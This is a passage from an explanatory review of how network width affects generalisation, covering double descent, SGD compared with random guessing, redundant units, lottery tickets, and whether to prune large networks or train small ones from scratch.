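They proved a matching result for model size. When the model receives d random mixtures of a longer list of inputs and the learner uses the best λ for each d, increasing d never raises the expected error. Both proofs need inputs that vary equally in all directions. They also constructed a problem with very uneven noise in which, even with the best λ, training on two examples gives a slightly higher expected error than training on one.

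They also trained five-layer convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-100 with correct labels. With little or no weight decay, test error peaked as the networks widened. With the best weight decay for each width, test error fell almost steadily. The best value varied with width, so a designer who widens a network without retuning weight decay may still run into the peak. In the 2019 experiments, Nakkiran and colleagues found double descent even with weight decay, in a five-layer network trained on partly wrong labels.

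Early stopping often removes the peak too, because it ends training before the network has fitted the noise. One exception in the 2019 experiments was a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100 with correct labels, where the peak remained even when training stopped at the point of lowest test error.

Regularisation and early stopping help explain why the pattern went unnoticed for so long. Belkin and colleagues point out that statisticians nearly always regularise their most flexible models, and that practitioners usually stop training early.

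### Is the peak a result of counting parameters?

The classical theory predicts that test error will rise with a model's complexity. Double descent contradicts this prediction only if the number of parameters measures complexity. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) makes this argument, citing Curth and colleagues, who question whether parameter counts measure the complexity of non-linear models.

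The regression example shows the force of the argument. The number of weights rises steadily down the table, but the length of the fitted weights peaks at the threshold. Sorted by length instead, the five rows have risks of 0.93, 0.75, 0.25, 2.25 and 2.59, which is an ordinary U. (The full curve is less tidy, because models on opposite sides of the threshold can have the same length and different risks.)

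Belkin and colleagues' curve for random forests is also open to this objection. Its horizontal axis measures the number of leaves per tree until a single tree can fit the data, and after that the number of trees. Extra leaves let a tree fit more detail, whereas averaging more trees smooths the prediction, so it is unsurprising that the curve turns downwards after the switch.

The objection removes much of the paradox, but it doesn't help someone choose a width, because adding units to a layer increases the number of parameters, and test error can rise as that number grows.

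In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson argues that double descent is not peculiar to deep learning. He traces it at least to the physicist Manfred Opper, three decades before Belkin and colleagues, and shows it in both a ResNet-18 and a linear model. He also describes how PAC-Bayes bounds can follow the curve. Past the threshold, larger models fit the training data about equally well but are more compressible, so the bounds improve.

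*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* also questions how much the peak matters in practice. Double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size, possibly because developers regularise these models. Another likely reason is that large language models usually train on far more tokens than they have parameters, so they never come close to fitting all their training data.

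### What recent width sweeps found

Karakasis and Sidiropoulos (2026), in *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products*, varied the hidden layer of an MNIST network from 2 to 10,000 units, using training sets of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 60,000 images and no explicit regularisation. Test error fell steadily with width for every training set, with no peak. They report that ten units or fewer were enough to fit every training set perfectly, which is surprising for 60,000 images. By that account, nearly all the widths they tested were past the threshold for a perfect fit.

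*Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) puts the threshold for about 10,000 MNIST images at a width of 32. Test error on MNIST again showed no peak, falling from 10.3% at a width of 8 to 4.6% at 32, and to 3.1% in a network with 93 times as many parameters as training images. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 did show a peak near the size at which it began to fit the training images, and its test error then fell steadily as the network grew to 4.15 million parameters. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) likewise reports that wrong labels strengthen the peak and that deep networks do not always have one.

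Very wide networks can also have a high test error because of their training settings rather than the width itself. *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions* (2026) describes a network with 784 inputs and 10 outputs whose test error fell as the hidden layer grew from about 50 to 1,000 units, then rose at larger widths. With 4,000 to 8,000 units, the training error was zero but the test error was very large. Training for longer reduced the test error only slowly, but a learning rate of 0.01 and 4,000 passes through the data brought it back down.

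Theory does not yet fully explain these experiments. Huang and Deng (2026) report in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* that the peak has an exact mathematical description in linear regression, in networks with random fixed features and in kernel methods, a related family of models. For deep non-linear networks, they write that a complete account "remains elusive". Partial results suggest that the harm from fitting noise depends on the number of examples and on the strength of the signal relative to the noise.

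### Conditions under which width hurts

Adding width is most likely to raise the test error when the network can only just fit its training set, the data has wrong labels or hard-to-separate classes, and training runs to the end with little or no weight decay. If the labels are correct and the classes are easy to separate, the test error usually levels off or falls steadily as width increases.

Counting parameters is an unreliable way to find the threshold. For 10,000 MNIST images, Belkin and colleagues' rule of images times classes puts it at 100,000 parameters, but the network in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* reached it with only 27,562. One probable reason is that Belkin and colleagues trained with a squared-error loss, which reaches zero only when the network matches ten target values for each image. A classifier reaches zero training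 error when it gives the right class the highest score for every image.

Training error is a better guide. If it barely reaches zero, or reaches zero only at the end of a long run, a modest increase in width may raise the test error. The designer can then make the network much wider, or keep the current width and tune the weight decay.

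## Does the benefit come from the extra weights, the width or the way the network is trained?

Widening a layer adds weights as well as units, and changes which of the many possible solutions SGD reaches. An ordinary width sweep, such as the one in the 2018 study, cannot separate these effects because they all change together. Other researchers have held one fixed while varying another.

### More units, the same number of weights

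Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020), in *Are Wider Nets Better Given the Same Number of Parameters?*, widened networks without adding weights. Before training, they multiplied the number of units in a dense network, then permanently removed randomly chosen connections until it had its original number of weights. Each unit therefore received input from only a random sample of the units in the previous layer.

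They also tried two other methods. The first replaced each weight table with the product of two thinner tables. This replacement lowered accuracy, probably by changing the path that SGD takes. Accuracy then rose with width, but the widened networks usually did no better than an ordinary ResNet18. The second method narrowed every second layer and widened the rest, which gave almost no gain.

With random deletion, they trained this family of ResNet18s on ImageNet:

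| Channels in first layer | Dense network: weights (millions) | Dense network: test accuracy | Connections kept at 11.7 million weights | Test accuracy at 11.7 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 11.7 | 68.03% | 100% | 68.03% |
| 90 | 22.8 | 69.11% | 51% | 69.56% |
| 128 | 45.7 | 70.22% | 26% | 70.02% |
| 181 | 90.7 | 70.91% | 13% | 70.66% |
| 256 | 180.6 | 71.89% | 6% | 70.53% |

At 181 channels, the sparse network gained 2.63 points over the starting network. The dense one gained 2.88 points with nearly eight times as many weights, so about nine-tenths of the improvement came without extra weights. At 256 channels, the dense network was still improving, but the sparse one had stopped. The sparse network's training accuracy began to fall at about the same width, which suggests that SGD has trouble fitting even the training data with so few connections.

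Golubeva and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The gain was largest for difficult tasks and for small networks that could not fit their training data, so part of it comes from better fitting rather than better generalisation. Networks that did fit the training data still gained, but less.

They also ran a small test on MNIST, using networks with one hidden layer and 3,970 weights. A dense network of that size has five hidden units, and it got about 90% of test images right. The best sparse networks, with 80 or 160 hidden units, got 96.3%. At 80 units, the average unit had about 50 connections, compared with 794 for a dense unit. Deleting connections from the large first layer worked better than deleting them from the small output layer, where the best networks kept over 80% of their connections.

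A wider ReLU layer can draw more complicated boundaries between classes, which might explain the gain on its own. To check this, the MNIST test was repeated without ReLU, so that the boundaries stayed straight at any width. Accuracy still rose from about 90% to 92.7%, with the best result at 40 units. However, part of this 2.7-point gain may come from the fact that a linear network can compute more functions with ten hidden units than with five. With five, the product of the two weight matrices has rank 5 at most, whereas ten classes can use up to nine independent directions.

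### SGD against guessing

Perhaps most of the weight settings that fit the training data also generalise well, in which case any method of finding one would do. Researchers call this the volume hypothesis, because good solutions would take up most of the volume in the space of fitting weights. They test it with guess and check, which draws all the weights at random and repeats until the network classifies every training example correctly. Guess and check does not favour some fitting networks over others, so if width improves its results, the cause must be the architecture, whereas if width helps only SGD, the cause lies in the training.

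Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, made this comparison for LeNet (a small, early convolutional network), a fully connected network and a small ResNet. A function that labels at random has a one in 65,536 chance of getting all of 16 two-class examples right, and a chance of about one in four billion for 32. Because guessing so rarely succeeds, they used only two classes at a time, such as zeros and sevens or birds and ships, with at most 32 training images from MNIST or 24 from CIFAR-10.

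In 2023, Chiang and colleagues found that guess and check did about as well as SGD, and credited the architecture. Peleg and Hein traced this result to the starting weights, which were much larger than usual. Large weights produce large scores, so the loss is almost zero as soon as the network gets every training image right. SGD then practically stops, with some images still close to the boundary between the classes. With 16 images of zeros and sevens, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy from these starting weights, against 82.8% for guess and check. From standard starting weights, SGD averaged 96.3%. The size of the weights made no difference to guess and check, because scaling all the weights of a layer by the same factor doesn't change the network's answers.

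With standard starting weights, wider networks trained by SGD had higher test accuracy in all three architectures. The accuracy of guess and check stayed about the same, apart from a slight rise for LeNet on CIFAR-10 at the smallest widths. The chance that a random network fitted the training images also stayed constant. Width therefore helped SGD reach good solutions without making them more common. The wider networks trained by SGD also had larger margins, measured by how far an image can move before its predicted label changes.

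Two further checks support this reading. When SGD started from a network that guess and check had found, which already fitted every training image, it almost always improved the test accuracy. When the narrowest network was trained on 400 images instead of a few dozen, it fitted them all and generalised well. The narrow network can therefore represent a good solution, but SGD does not find it from a few dozen images. The idea that width acts as a parallel search would also predict this.

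Depth had the opposite effect. Adding layers consistently lowered the accuracy of guess and check, while SGD's accuracy stayed level or fell. A deeper network was also less likely to fit the training images by chance. Since both methods followed a similar trend, Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, since deeper networks often do better with plenty of data. It is unknown whether SGD's advantage from width has the same cause on 50,000 images, because nobody can run guess and check on that many.

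### A case where guessing provably fails

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem simple enough for proofs. The learner must reconstruct a hidden low-rank table of numbers from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the table's entries. The network's output is the product of several weight tables, sometimes with an activation function between them, and width is the size of the inner tables. In the experiments, the hidden table had 25 entries and rank 1, and the learner had 15 measurements. The test loss measured the error in the ten directions that the measurements did not cover.

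They proved that guess and check gets worse as width grows, until its performance approaches that of a single random draw that ignores the data. With two weight tables, each entry of their product is a sum of k random terms, one per hidden unit. As k grows, the entries behave more like independent draws from a normal distribution, so matching the 15 measurements gives less and less information about the other ten directions. When the weights come from a normal distribution, the advantage over a random draw shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k.

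Depth helps guess and check in this problem because the hidden table has rank 1. A product of many random tables stretches one direction far more than the others, so it is close to rank 1. Almost any deep network that fits the measurements is therefore close to a rank-1 table. For linear networks with suitable measurements, Alexander and colleagues proved that the chance of a bad result falls in proportion to 1/depth.

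Gradient descent did well at every width and depth tested, though less well with a variant of ReLU than with linear or tanh units. An earlier proof shows that, for two linear layers with very small starting weights, gradient descent recovers the hidden table with a probability that approaches 1 as the network widens. Together, the two proofs give a case in which a wide network needs gradient descent to generalise.

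The result on width does not cover ordinary ReLU networks, since it requires an activation function that is symmetric about zero, such as tanh. It also fixes in advance how closely a guess must match the measurements, so guess and check might still work with a stricter requirement. The result agrees with Peleg and Hein's finding that the benefit of width depends on training. The two studies reach different conclusions about depth, plausibly because they used different problems. Deep random networks favour low-rank answers, which suit a rank-1 table but may not suit photographs of birds and ships.

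### Why random networks do not fail completely

In October 2026, Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a more favourable result for random ReLU networks. They consider a network of width W and depth D with weights drawn uniformly from all the settings that fit n training examples. They assume that some smaller network, of width w and depth d, could have produced the labels. Up to constants and logarithms, the chance that the large network's prediction on a new input is wrong by more than a small tolerance is then at most

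wdWD / n

The large network has roughly W²D weights, so a guarantee based on the number of weights would be about W²D/n. With w = 10, d = 2 and W = 1,000, the new bound is 50 times smaller.

The proof counts the ways the large network can contain a copy of the small one. It copies the small network into w units of each layer and gives the other units biases so negative that they never respond. The weights leading out of these silent units can then take any value without affecting the output. In each layer, only about wW of the W² weights need particular values, which gives the product wWD. The factor d comes from the precision the copied weights need, because small errors in them can grow from layer to layer. Since so many weights are free, copies of the small network fill a large part of the space of fitting networks, much larger than the part filled by networks that fit the training data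 but generalise badly.

This result mostly agrees with the other two. The bound rises in proportion to W, so extra width weakens the guarantee moderately, and the bound gives no reason to expect width to help. This fits the image experiments, where the accuracy of guess and check stayed flat as width grew. The bound is also consistent with the proof that guessing falls to chance as width grows without limit, because for a fixed number of examples it eventually passes 1 and guarantees nothing. The bound rises with depth too, but an upper limit cannot show that depth does harm. Madhow and Wang call the penalty for an oversized network relatively mild and see this as a reason to over-parameterise, but they also cite both earlier studies as evidence that architecture is not the whole explanation.

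| Study | Guess and check, more width | Guess and check, more depth | Gradient training, more width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein, images | Accuracy unchanged | Accuracy falls | Accuracy rises |
| Alexander and colleagues, low-rank tables | Falls to chance | Improves | Good throughout |
| Madhow and Wang, ReLU networks | Error bound rises | Error bound rises | Not studied |

### Averaging over copies

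Surplus units that nearly copy each other, as in the XOR problem, could still lower the test error if each carried the same signal with its own random noise, because averaging them would cancel some of the noise. Averaging m independent measurements typically divides the error of a single measurement by √m.

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, looked for this in trained networks. They kept a random subset of units in the last hidden layer, set the rest to zero and measured the test error without retraining, using 500 random subsets of each size. They compared this with the error of 20 of the widest networks combined, which is roughly what unlimited averaging could achieve.

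Once the random subset was large enough, the gap between its error and this reference error shrank as one over the square root of its size, so four times as many units halved the gap. The subset also did about as well as a full network trained at that width. The minimum size for this was about 50 of 512 units for telling odd digits from even ones, about 100 of 512 for CIFAR-10, and about 200 of 1,024 for CIFAR-100. In smaller subsets, the error fell faster with each added unit because each still contributed new information.

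Doimo and colleagues also found that a linear formula could reconstruct the whole layer's activations almost perfectly from subsets of units above the minimum size, and that the small remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated between units, as independent noise would be. Doimo and colleagues call such a subset a clone. By these measurements, the last layer of their CIFAR-10 network held about five clones, each able to classify nearly all the training images correctly on its own.

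The results come from a fully connected network on the digits, and from Wide-ResNet-28 and DenseNet40, two convolutional networks, on the small photographs. Clones appeared only under certain conditions:

- The network had to reach zero training error. A ResNet50 with as many as 8,192 units in its last hidden layer still got about 8% of its ImageNet training images wrong, and had no clones.
- Training had to include weight decay. The same Wide-ResNet-28 without it had no clones on CIFAR-10, although its last layer was far wider than necessary.
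- Training had to continue long enough. On CIFAR-10, the full network reached zero training error after about 160 passes through the data, and the larger subsets needed about 20 more.

The width of the earlier layers matters too. Widening only the last hidden layer of a narrow network did not reduce its test error, while widening the intermediate layers produced redundancy even when the last layer stayed the same size.

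Averaging over clones cannot be the only benefit of width. The 2018 study used no weight decay, and test error still fell as its networks grew. Width also helped on ImageNet, both in the ResNet18s with a fixed number of weights and in the ResNet50s that had no clones. The square-root rule doesn't always hold. Doimo and colleagues cite work by Geiger and colleagues in which, without weight decay, the excess error fell in proportion to the width rather than to its square root. Doimo and colleagues suggest that weight decay may explain the difference.

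### Units a network could do without

Casper and colleagues measured surplus units in a broader range of networks. They call a unit prunable if deleting it barely changes the network's output, and redundant if a weighted sum of other units can reproduce its activity. A unit can be redundant without being prunable. Suppose two units always have identical activity, and their outgoing weights to one output are 100.5 and −99.5. Together they act like a single unit with a weight of 1, so one of them is redundant, but deleting either without adjusting the other's weight would change the output drastically. A unit can also be prunable without being redundant if it responds to something that no other unit detects but its outgoing weights are zero.

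To count prunable units, they deleted units at random and recorded how many could be removed before 20% of the predicted labels changed. To count redundant units, they found how many independent directions were needed to capture 95% of the variation in each layer, and counted any units beyond that number as redundant. They applied both measures to networks from a quarter to four times the standard width.

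Each doubling of the width more than doubled the numbers of prunable units and of redundant units, with two exceptions. These were redundant units in Inception-v3, an image network trained on ImageNet, and prunable units in a ResNet56 trained on random labels. The numbers of non-prunable and non-redundant units also grew with width, but more slowly. Extra width therefore adds some capacity that the network uses, along with a growing surplus.

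Networks that had memorised random labels also developed redundant units, and the number of these still more than doubled each time the width doubled. Having many redundant units, like neural collapse, is therefore not evidence of good generalisation. A network with many redundant units behaves like a smaller one, which helps explain why extra width does little harm.

Weight decay, dropout and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) had only modest effects on these trends. Clones were found to need weight decay, but the test for clones is stricter. Each clone must carry the full information of the layer, with independent noise, whereas a unit counts as redundant if the others roughly reproduce its activity. The scale of the starting weights had a larger effect. Changing only that scale in one network changed how much of the surplus was prunable units and how much was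 redundant units, although test accuracy held up with width in both cases.

### Fixed features and learned features

Much of the theory of wide networks describes a limit in which training hardly changes the hidden units. The central quantity is the neural tangent kernel, which takes two inputs, computes the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights for each, and takes the dot product of the two gradients. It measures how much a training step that raises the output for one input also raises it for the other.

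In a network of moderate size, the kernel changes during training because the hidden units change what they respond to. As width grows without limit, with suitably scaled weights and small training steps, each weight needs to move less and less, because many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that the kernel then stays fixed, so training the network is the same as training a linear model on features set at the start. Neyshabur and colleagues measured a fall in unit capacity as width increased, which is a step towards this limit. In the feature-learning regime, the hidden units change enough to detect patterns that they did not detect with their starting weights.

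A network with fixed features can still classify well. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) compared real networks on CIFAR-10 with exact calculations for infinitely wide ones, whose features stay fixed during training. Among fully connected networks, the infinite versions were more accurate than the real ones. Averaging several real networks closed the gap, so the real ones had been less accurate mainly because their predictions varied with the random starting weights. Among convolutional networks that average each feature over the whole image, as most modern ones do, the real networks were more accurate, and combining several of them increased the difference.

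Ordinary training practices also make real networks behave differently from the infinite-width limit. Lee and colleagues found that weight decay and large learning rates both do this, even in wide networks, and that weight decay improved accuracy by one to two points. Accuracy usually rose steadily with width, but one convolutional network without the averaging step was most accurate at an intermediate width under one way of scaling the weights. Double descent can't explain this exception, because even the narrowest version had more parameters than it needed to fit the data.

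Golubeva and colleagues use a related kernel, which treats only the output weights as trainable, to explain why wide, sparse networks do well. They suggest that a network performs best when its kernel before training is closest to the infinite-width one. For one hidden layer with m inputs and h units, where each unit keeps a share p of its connections, the average squared distance is approximately

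(1/4m) × [ ¼(1/√p − 1)² + 0.9m/h ]

The term with p grows as connections disappear, and the term with h shrinks as units are added. If the number of weights is fixed, p falls as h rises, so some intermediate width is best. With a budget equal to eight dense units on MNIST's 784 pixels, the formula's minimum is at about 170 units, each with roughly 5% of its connections. Among such networks trained on 2,048 MNIST images, the best test accuracy came at a width close to the one with the smallest distance. This is a correlation in one small network, and it concerns the kernel before training.

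Their ImageNet gains probably still belong to the feature-learning regime, since those ResNets trained with weight decay and a large initial learning rate. Doimo and colleagues explicitly place their clones in that regime. The success of gradient descent on low-rank tables belongs there too, because its weights start close to zero and have to grow many times over. The proof that guessing fails, however, relies on the same kind of infinite-width limit as the kernel theory. The parity experiments also belong to the feature-learning regime, because their units had to move towards the relevant inputs. The comparison of SGD with guessing on images is harder to place, because Peleg and Hein measured margins and accuracy but not how far the hidden features moved. Surplus units are also harder to place, because Casper and colleagues found them with and without weight decay and from starting weights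 of different sizes.

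## Is it better to train a wide network and compress it, or to train a small one?

Since a wide trained network contains many redundant units, a designer who needs a small network can train a wide one and cut it down, or train a small one. A fair comparison requires both routes to end at the same size and use the same total amount of training. Researchers have measured that amount in hours, passes through the data, arithmetic operations or tokens of text, and some of their disagreement comes from using different measures.

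### Large models, heavily compressed

Li, Wallace and colleagues (2020) make the best-known case for training a large network in *Train Large, Then Compress*. They trained RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in words hidden from a text, on about 3.4 billion words from Wikipedia and books. The versions they trained had 3 to 24 layers, each 256 to 1,536 units wide. Every model got the same training time of 1,000,000 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, calculated from how long each step took on one graphics processor. The larger models therefore took fewer steps and stopped well short of convergence, the point at which further training hardly helps.

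Even so, the larger models reached a lower error in the same time. With this much text, the difficulty is fitting the data, and larger models reduce the training error faster at each step. A larger model also takes less extra time than its size suggests, because processors often spend longer moving numbers in and out of memory than multiplying them.

Larger models did not always train faster. In a translation task, a six-layer model 2,048 units wide learned more slowly in wall-clock time than one 1,024 units wide. When the researchers cut RoBERTa's training text to 5% of the original, the 24-layer model trained no faster than the 12-layer one, and at 1% the largest models overfitted and did worse.

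Li and colleagues then adapted each model to MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, and compressed it. They set the 15% of weights closest to zero to zero, trained briefly until the model had nearly recovered its accuracy, and repeated this until up to 90% of the weights were zero. To quantise the models, they stored each weight in 8, 6 or 4 bits instead of 32. At most memory budgets, the most accurate model was a large one compressed heavily. Removing 30 to 40% of the weights and storing the rest in 6 to 8 bits worked particularly well. This leaves 11% to 18% of the original memory, not counting the space needed to record the positions of the remaining weights.

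The larger models were further from convergence, which might have made them easier to compress. To test this, Li and colleagues took models from several stages of training, fine-tuned each on MNLI and quantised it to 4 bits. Models lost about as much accuracy whichever stage they came from, but small models lost much more than large ones.

Their explanation is that the weights of larger models are easier to approximate. When they quantised a model to 4 bits or set 60% of its weights to zero, the weights changed less on average in larger models, and the size of the change varied less. However, the models in this test differed in depth, with 6, 12 and 24 layers, so it doesn't show that the same is true of wider layers.

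Deep models also tolerated pruning better than wide ones. A model with 24 layers of 768 units beat one with 12 layers of 1,536 units at most budgets. The number of weights in a layer grows with the square of its width, so the wider model started with roughly twice as many weights and had to lose a larger share of them to fit the same budget. The study is therefore stronger evidence for training large models than for training wide ones.

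Li and colleagues measured memory but not speed, which depends heavily on the hardware. For pruned models, they counted the nonzero weights. They also did not retrain the pruned networks from random weights, which would have shown whether the large model was needed.

### Lottery tickets

If a small part of a trained network can do the whole job, it is natural to ask why nobody trains that part alone. The usual experience was that heavily pruned networks learn poorly from random weights. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that the starting weights are to blame. According to their hypothesis, a large random network contains a small subnetwork that can match the full network's test accuracy in at most the same number of training steps, provided it keeps its own starting weights. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket and looked for one as follows:

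1. Give a network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. In each layer, remove the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero (10% in the output layer).
4. Reset every surviving weight to its saved starting value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network is small enough, then train it once more.
6. As a control, keep the same connections, draw new random starting weights and train again.

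At 20% per round, about 0.8ⁿ of the weights remain after n rounds, or 21% after seven rounds and 3.5% after fifteen.

Frankle and Carbin (2019) trained a network on MNIST with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units and 266,000 weights. They pruned it, reset the remaining weights to their initial values, and retrained the result, which they called a winning ticket. With 21% of the weights left, the ticket reached its lowest error on held-back images 38% sooner than the full network. With 13.5% left, its test accuracy was more than 0.3 percentage points higher than the full network's, and it matched the full network down to 3.6%. When they gave the 21% ticket new random starting weights instead, it took about 2.5 times as many steps and ended half a point less accurate. In three small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the best tickets were 3.3 to 3.5 points more accurate than the full networks.

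Frankle and Carbin conjectured that SGD finds a subnetwork with good starting weights and mainly trains that subnetwork. A larger network would then be easier to train because it contains more subnetworks, much as a wide layer has more chances of containing a useful unit. They did not test this conjecture, but they ruled out the idea that the weights left after pruning start close to their final values, since these weights moved further during training than the others. This may be partly because the pruning rule keeps weights that have grown.

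The procedure also doesn't save training computation, because finding a ticket takes fifteen or more full training runs. The ticket shows that a small network could have learned the task, but we can identify that network only after training the large one.

### Resetting to an early step

On CIFAR-10, Frankle and Carbin found no winning tickets with this procedure in two deeper networks, VGG-19 and a 20-layer ResNet, at the standard learning rate of 0.1. They found tickets after lowering the rate or raising it gradually at the start of training, but the ResNet still had none at 0.1, even with the gradual increase.

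*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) reports that a full ResNet50 had a test accuracy of about 76.1% on ImageNet. A pruned ResNet50 that was reset to its starting weights and retrained reached 73.7%, hardly better than the 73.4% it reached from new random weights.

To see what had gone wrong, the researchers made two copies of a network and trained them on the same images in different random orders. They then mixed the two sets of weights in various proportions and measured the error of each mixture. They counted the network as stable if the mixtures were as good as the copies, which meant the order of the images had made no important difference. When the copies of a full 20-layer ResNet separated at the very start of training, some mixtures did no better than random guessing. When they separated after 2,000 steps, or 3% of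 training, the mixtures were as good as the copies. ResNet50 became stable after about 20% of training.

The sparsest subnetworks reached full accuracy only when they were stable in this sense. Resetting the surviving weights to their values from an early training step, instead of their initial values, solved this problem and produced ResNet50 subnetworks that matched the full network on ImageNet. *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) had already reported that subnetworks gradually become more stable as the reset step gets later.

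The lottery comparison is weaker for these larger networks, because the subnetwork's good starting weights come partly from some training of the full network. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) describes a variant that relies more on this training, in which the surviving weights keep their trained values and only the learning-rate schedule restarts.

### What a ticket preserves

In an ordinary network, it is hard to tell what a good set of starting weights contains, so *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) uses a task where the weights are easy to interpret. The input is a list of on/off values, and the answer is yes if all four values in any of several known groups are on. A hidden unit that detects a group ends up with positive weights on all four of its values. Units that count against a yes end up with one positive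 and three negative weights on a group. The number of wrong signs measures how far a unit is from detecting a group.

They compared several first layers after training:

| First layer | Weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16 units, all connections | 256 | 70.7% |
| 32 units, random half of the connections | 256 | 73.6% |
| 32 units, half chosen by pruning, starting weights | 256 | 76.7% |
| 32 units, half chosen by pruning, weights from epoch 10 | 256 | 76.9% |
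| 32 units, all connections | 512 | 77.1% |

Spreading the same number of weights over twice as many units added 2.9 points, consistent with Golubeva and colleagues' results on sparse networks. Training the full layer first to find out which connections to keep added another 3.1 points.

The random half and the chosen half of the connections started with the same share of near-detectors (units with at most one wrong sign for a group), about 37% of all combinations of unit and group, but in different places. With the chosen connections, 69% of the combinations that became finished detectors had started as near-detectors, compared with 55% with the random ones. Near-detectors often failed when too many groups competed for the same unit. Retraining often rebuilt a detector in a different unit, so Bebchuk and Shavit conclude that a ticket preserves a workable set of near-detectors rather than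 particular units.

They compare their result to a cancer treatment that works in mice and don't claim that the same patterns exist in large networks. Still, the result shows one way a wide layer can help a small network obtained from it.

### Pruned image networks retrained from scratch

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, found that a pruned network often needs nothing from the large one, contrary to what lottery tickets suggest. They applied six methods of structured pruning to standard image networks and fine-tuned the results (trained them a little longer at a low learning rate). They then trained networks of the same pruned shape from scratch, starting from new random weights.

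They trained these networks for the same number of epochs as the large network. Because a small network does less arithmetic per epoch, they also did longer runs that used about as much computation as the large network. On ImageNet, they capped the longer runs at twice the usual number of epochs.

| Network and dataset | What pruning removed | Full network | Pruned, fine-tuned | Scratch, same epochs | Scratch, longer |
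|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Channels | 93.63% | 93.41% | 93.62% | 93.78% |
| ResNet34, ImageNet | Channels | 73.31% | 72.56% | 72.77% | 73.03% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | Blocks of layers | 76.12% | 71.82% | 72.55% | 73.41% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 60% of weights, one by one | 76.15% | 76.09% | 73.69% | 74.91% |

For structured pruning, the networks trained from scratch matched or beat the fine-tuned ones in most cases. For unstructured pruning on the CIFAR datasets, training from scratch usually did as well as fine-tuning unless pruning had removed about 95% of the weights. On ImageNet, it mostly fell short even with the longer run.

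Liu and colleagues concluded that structured pruning is useful mainly for finding good layer widths. In VGG-16, a method that removed 60% of all channels left the second to sixth layers almost untouched, at 64 to 255 channels, but cut the last six layers from 512 channels each to between 48 and 217. When trained from scratch, networks with widths found this way matched the accuracy of evenly pruned networks using about a fifth as many parameters. This agrees with the experiments in which ten units were enough for the last hidden layer. The same pattern of widths also worked well in VGG-19 on CIFAR-100, so a designer may be able to reuse it without training another large network. In ResNets and DenseNets, pruning tended to cut all stages about equally, and the resulting networks were often no better than evenly pruned ones.

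The result of their lottery ticket test depended on the learning rate. They removed 80% of the weights of a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, then trained what was left from either its original starting weights (the lottery ticket) or new random ones. At a low learning rate of 0.01, the ticket reached 90.92% accuracy and the random start 89.71%. At the usual rate of 0.1, they reached 91.83% and 91.69%, a difference within the noise. The random start at 0.1 also beat the ticket at 0.01.

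Frankle and Carbin replied that they saw the same thing in VGG-19 with up to 80% of the weights removed, but that beyond that the starting weights mattered. When they raised the learning rate gradually, their tickets matched the full network with up to 98.5% of the weights removed, while randomly restarted networks did much worse. A moderately pruned network may still have enough spare weights to learn from any reasonable start.

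Later results are mixed:

- *VACL* (2019) compared pruned ResNets with the same shapes trained from scratch and found a difference of at most 0.16%.
- In *Out-of-the-box channel pruned networks* (2020), random weights did at least as well as inherited ones even when the researchers chose the removed channels at random.
- *A Framework for Neural Network Pruning Using Gibbs Distributions* (2020) describes newer methods that adjust the weights and the choice of connections together during training, and these beat retraining from random weights.
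- The comparison in *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) generally favours fine-tuning, by a wide margin on ImageNet.

The training budget probably explains some of the disagreement. The survey cites evidence that pruned networks need more steps to converge from random weights, so a short run puts them at a disadvantage.

### The same test on a language model

*Small LLMs* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, June 2026) repeated the test on language models. Mingjie Sun and Zhuang Liu worked on both this study and the 2018 one. The team trained a model with the architecture of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 200 billion tokens of web text, then pruned it and retrained it on another 50 billion. They compared the result with models of the same pruned shape that started from random weights and trained on either the same 50 billion tokens or all 250 billion.

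They used six pruning methods:

- Minitron-depth removes the run of consecutive layers that the model can best do without.
- Minitron-width keeps the units with the strongest activity in each layer.
- FLAP keeps units whose activity varies most and feeds into large weights, along with the matching attention heads, the parts of a layer that combine information from different tokens.
- Sheared LLaMA learns which layers, units and heads to remove while it trains.
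- Wanda scores each weight by its size times the size of the input it multiplies, and removes the lowest scores.
- SparseGPT removes the weights that change a layer's output least, and adjusts the others to compensate.

Wanda and SparseGPT each have an unstructured version, which can remove any weight, and a 2:4 version, which must remove exactly two of every four neighbouring weights. The table gives the average accuracy on eight multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests at a pruning ratio of 50%.

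| Method | What it removes | Scratch, 50 billion tokens | Pruned and retrained | Scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron-depth | Layers | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Minitron-width | Units | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
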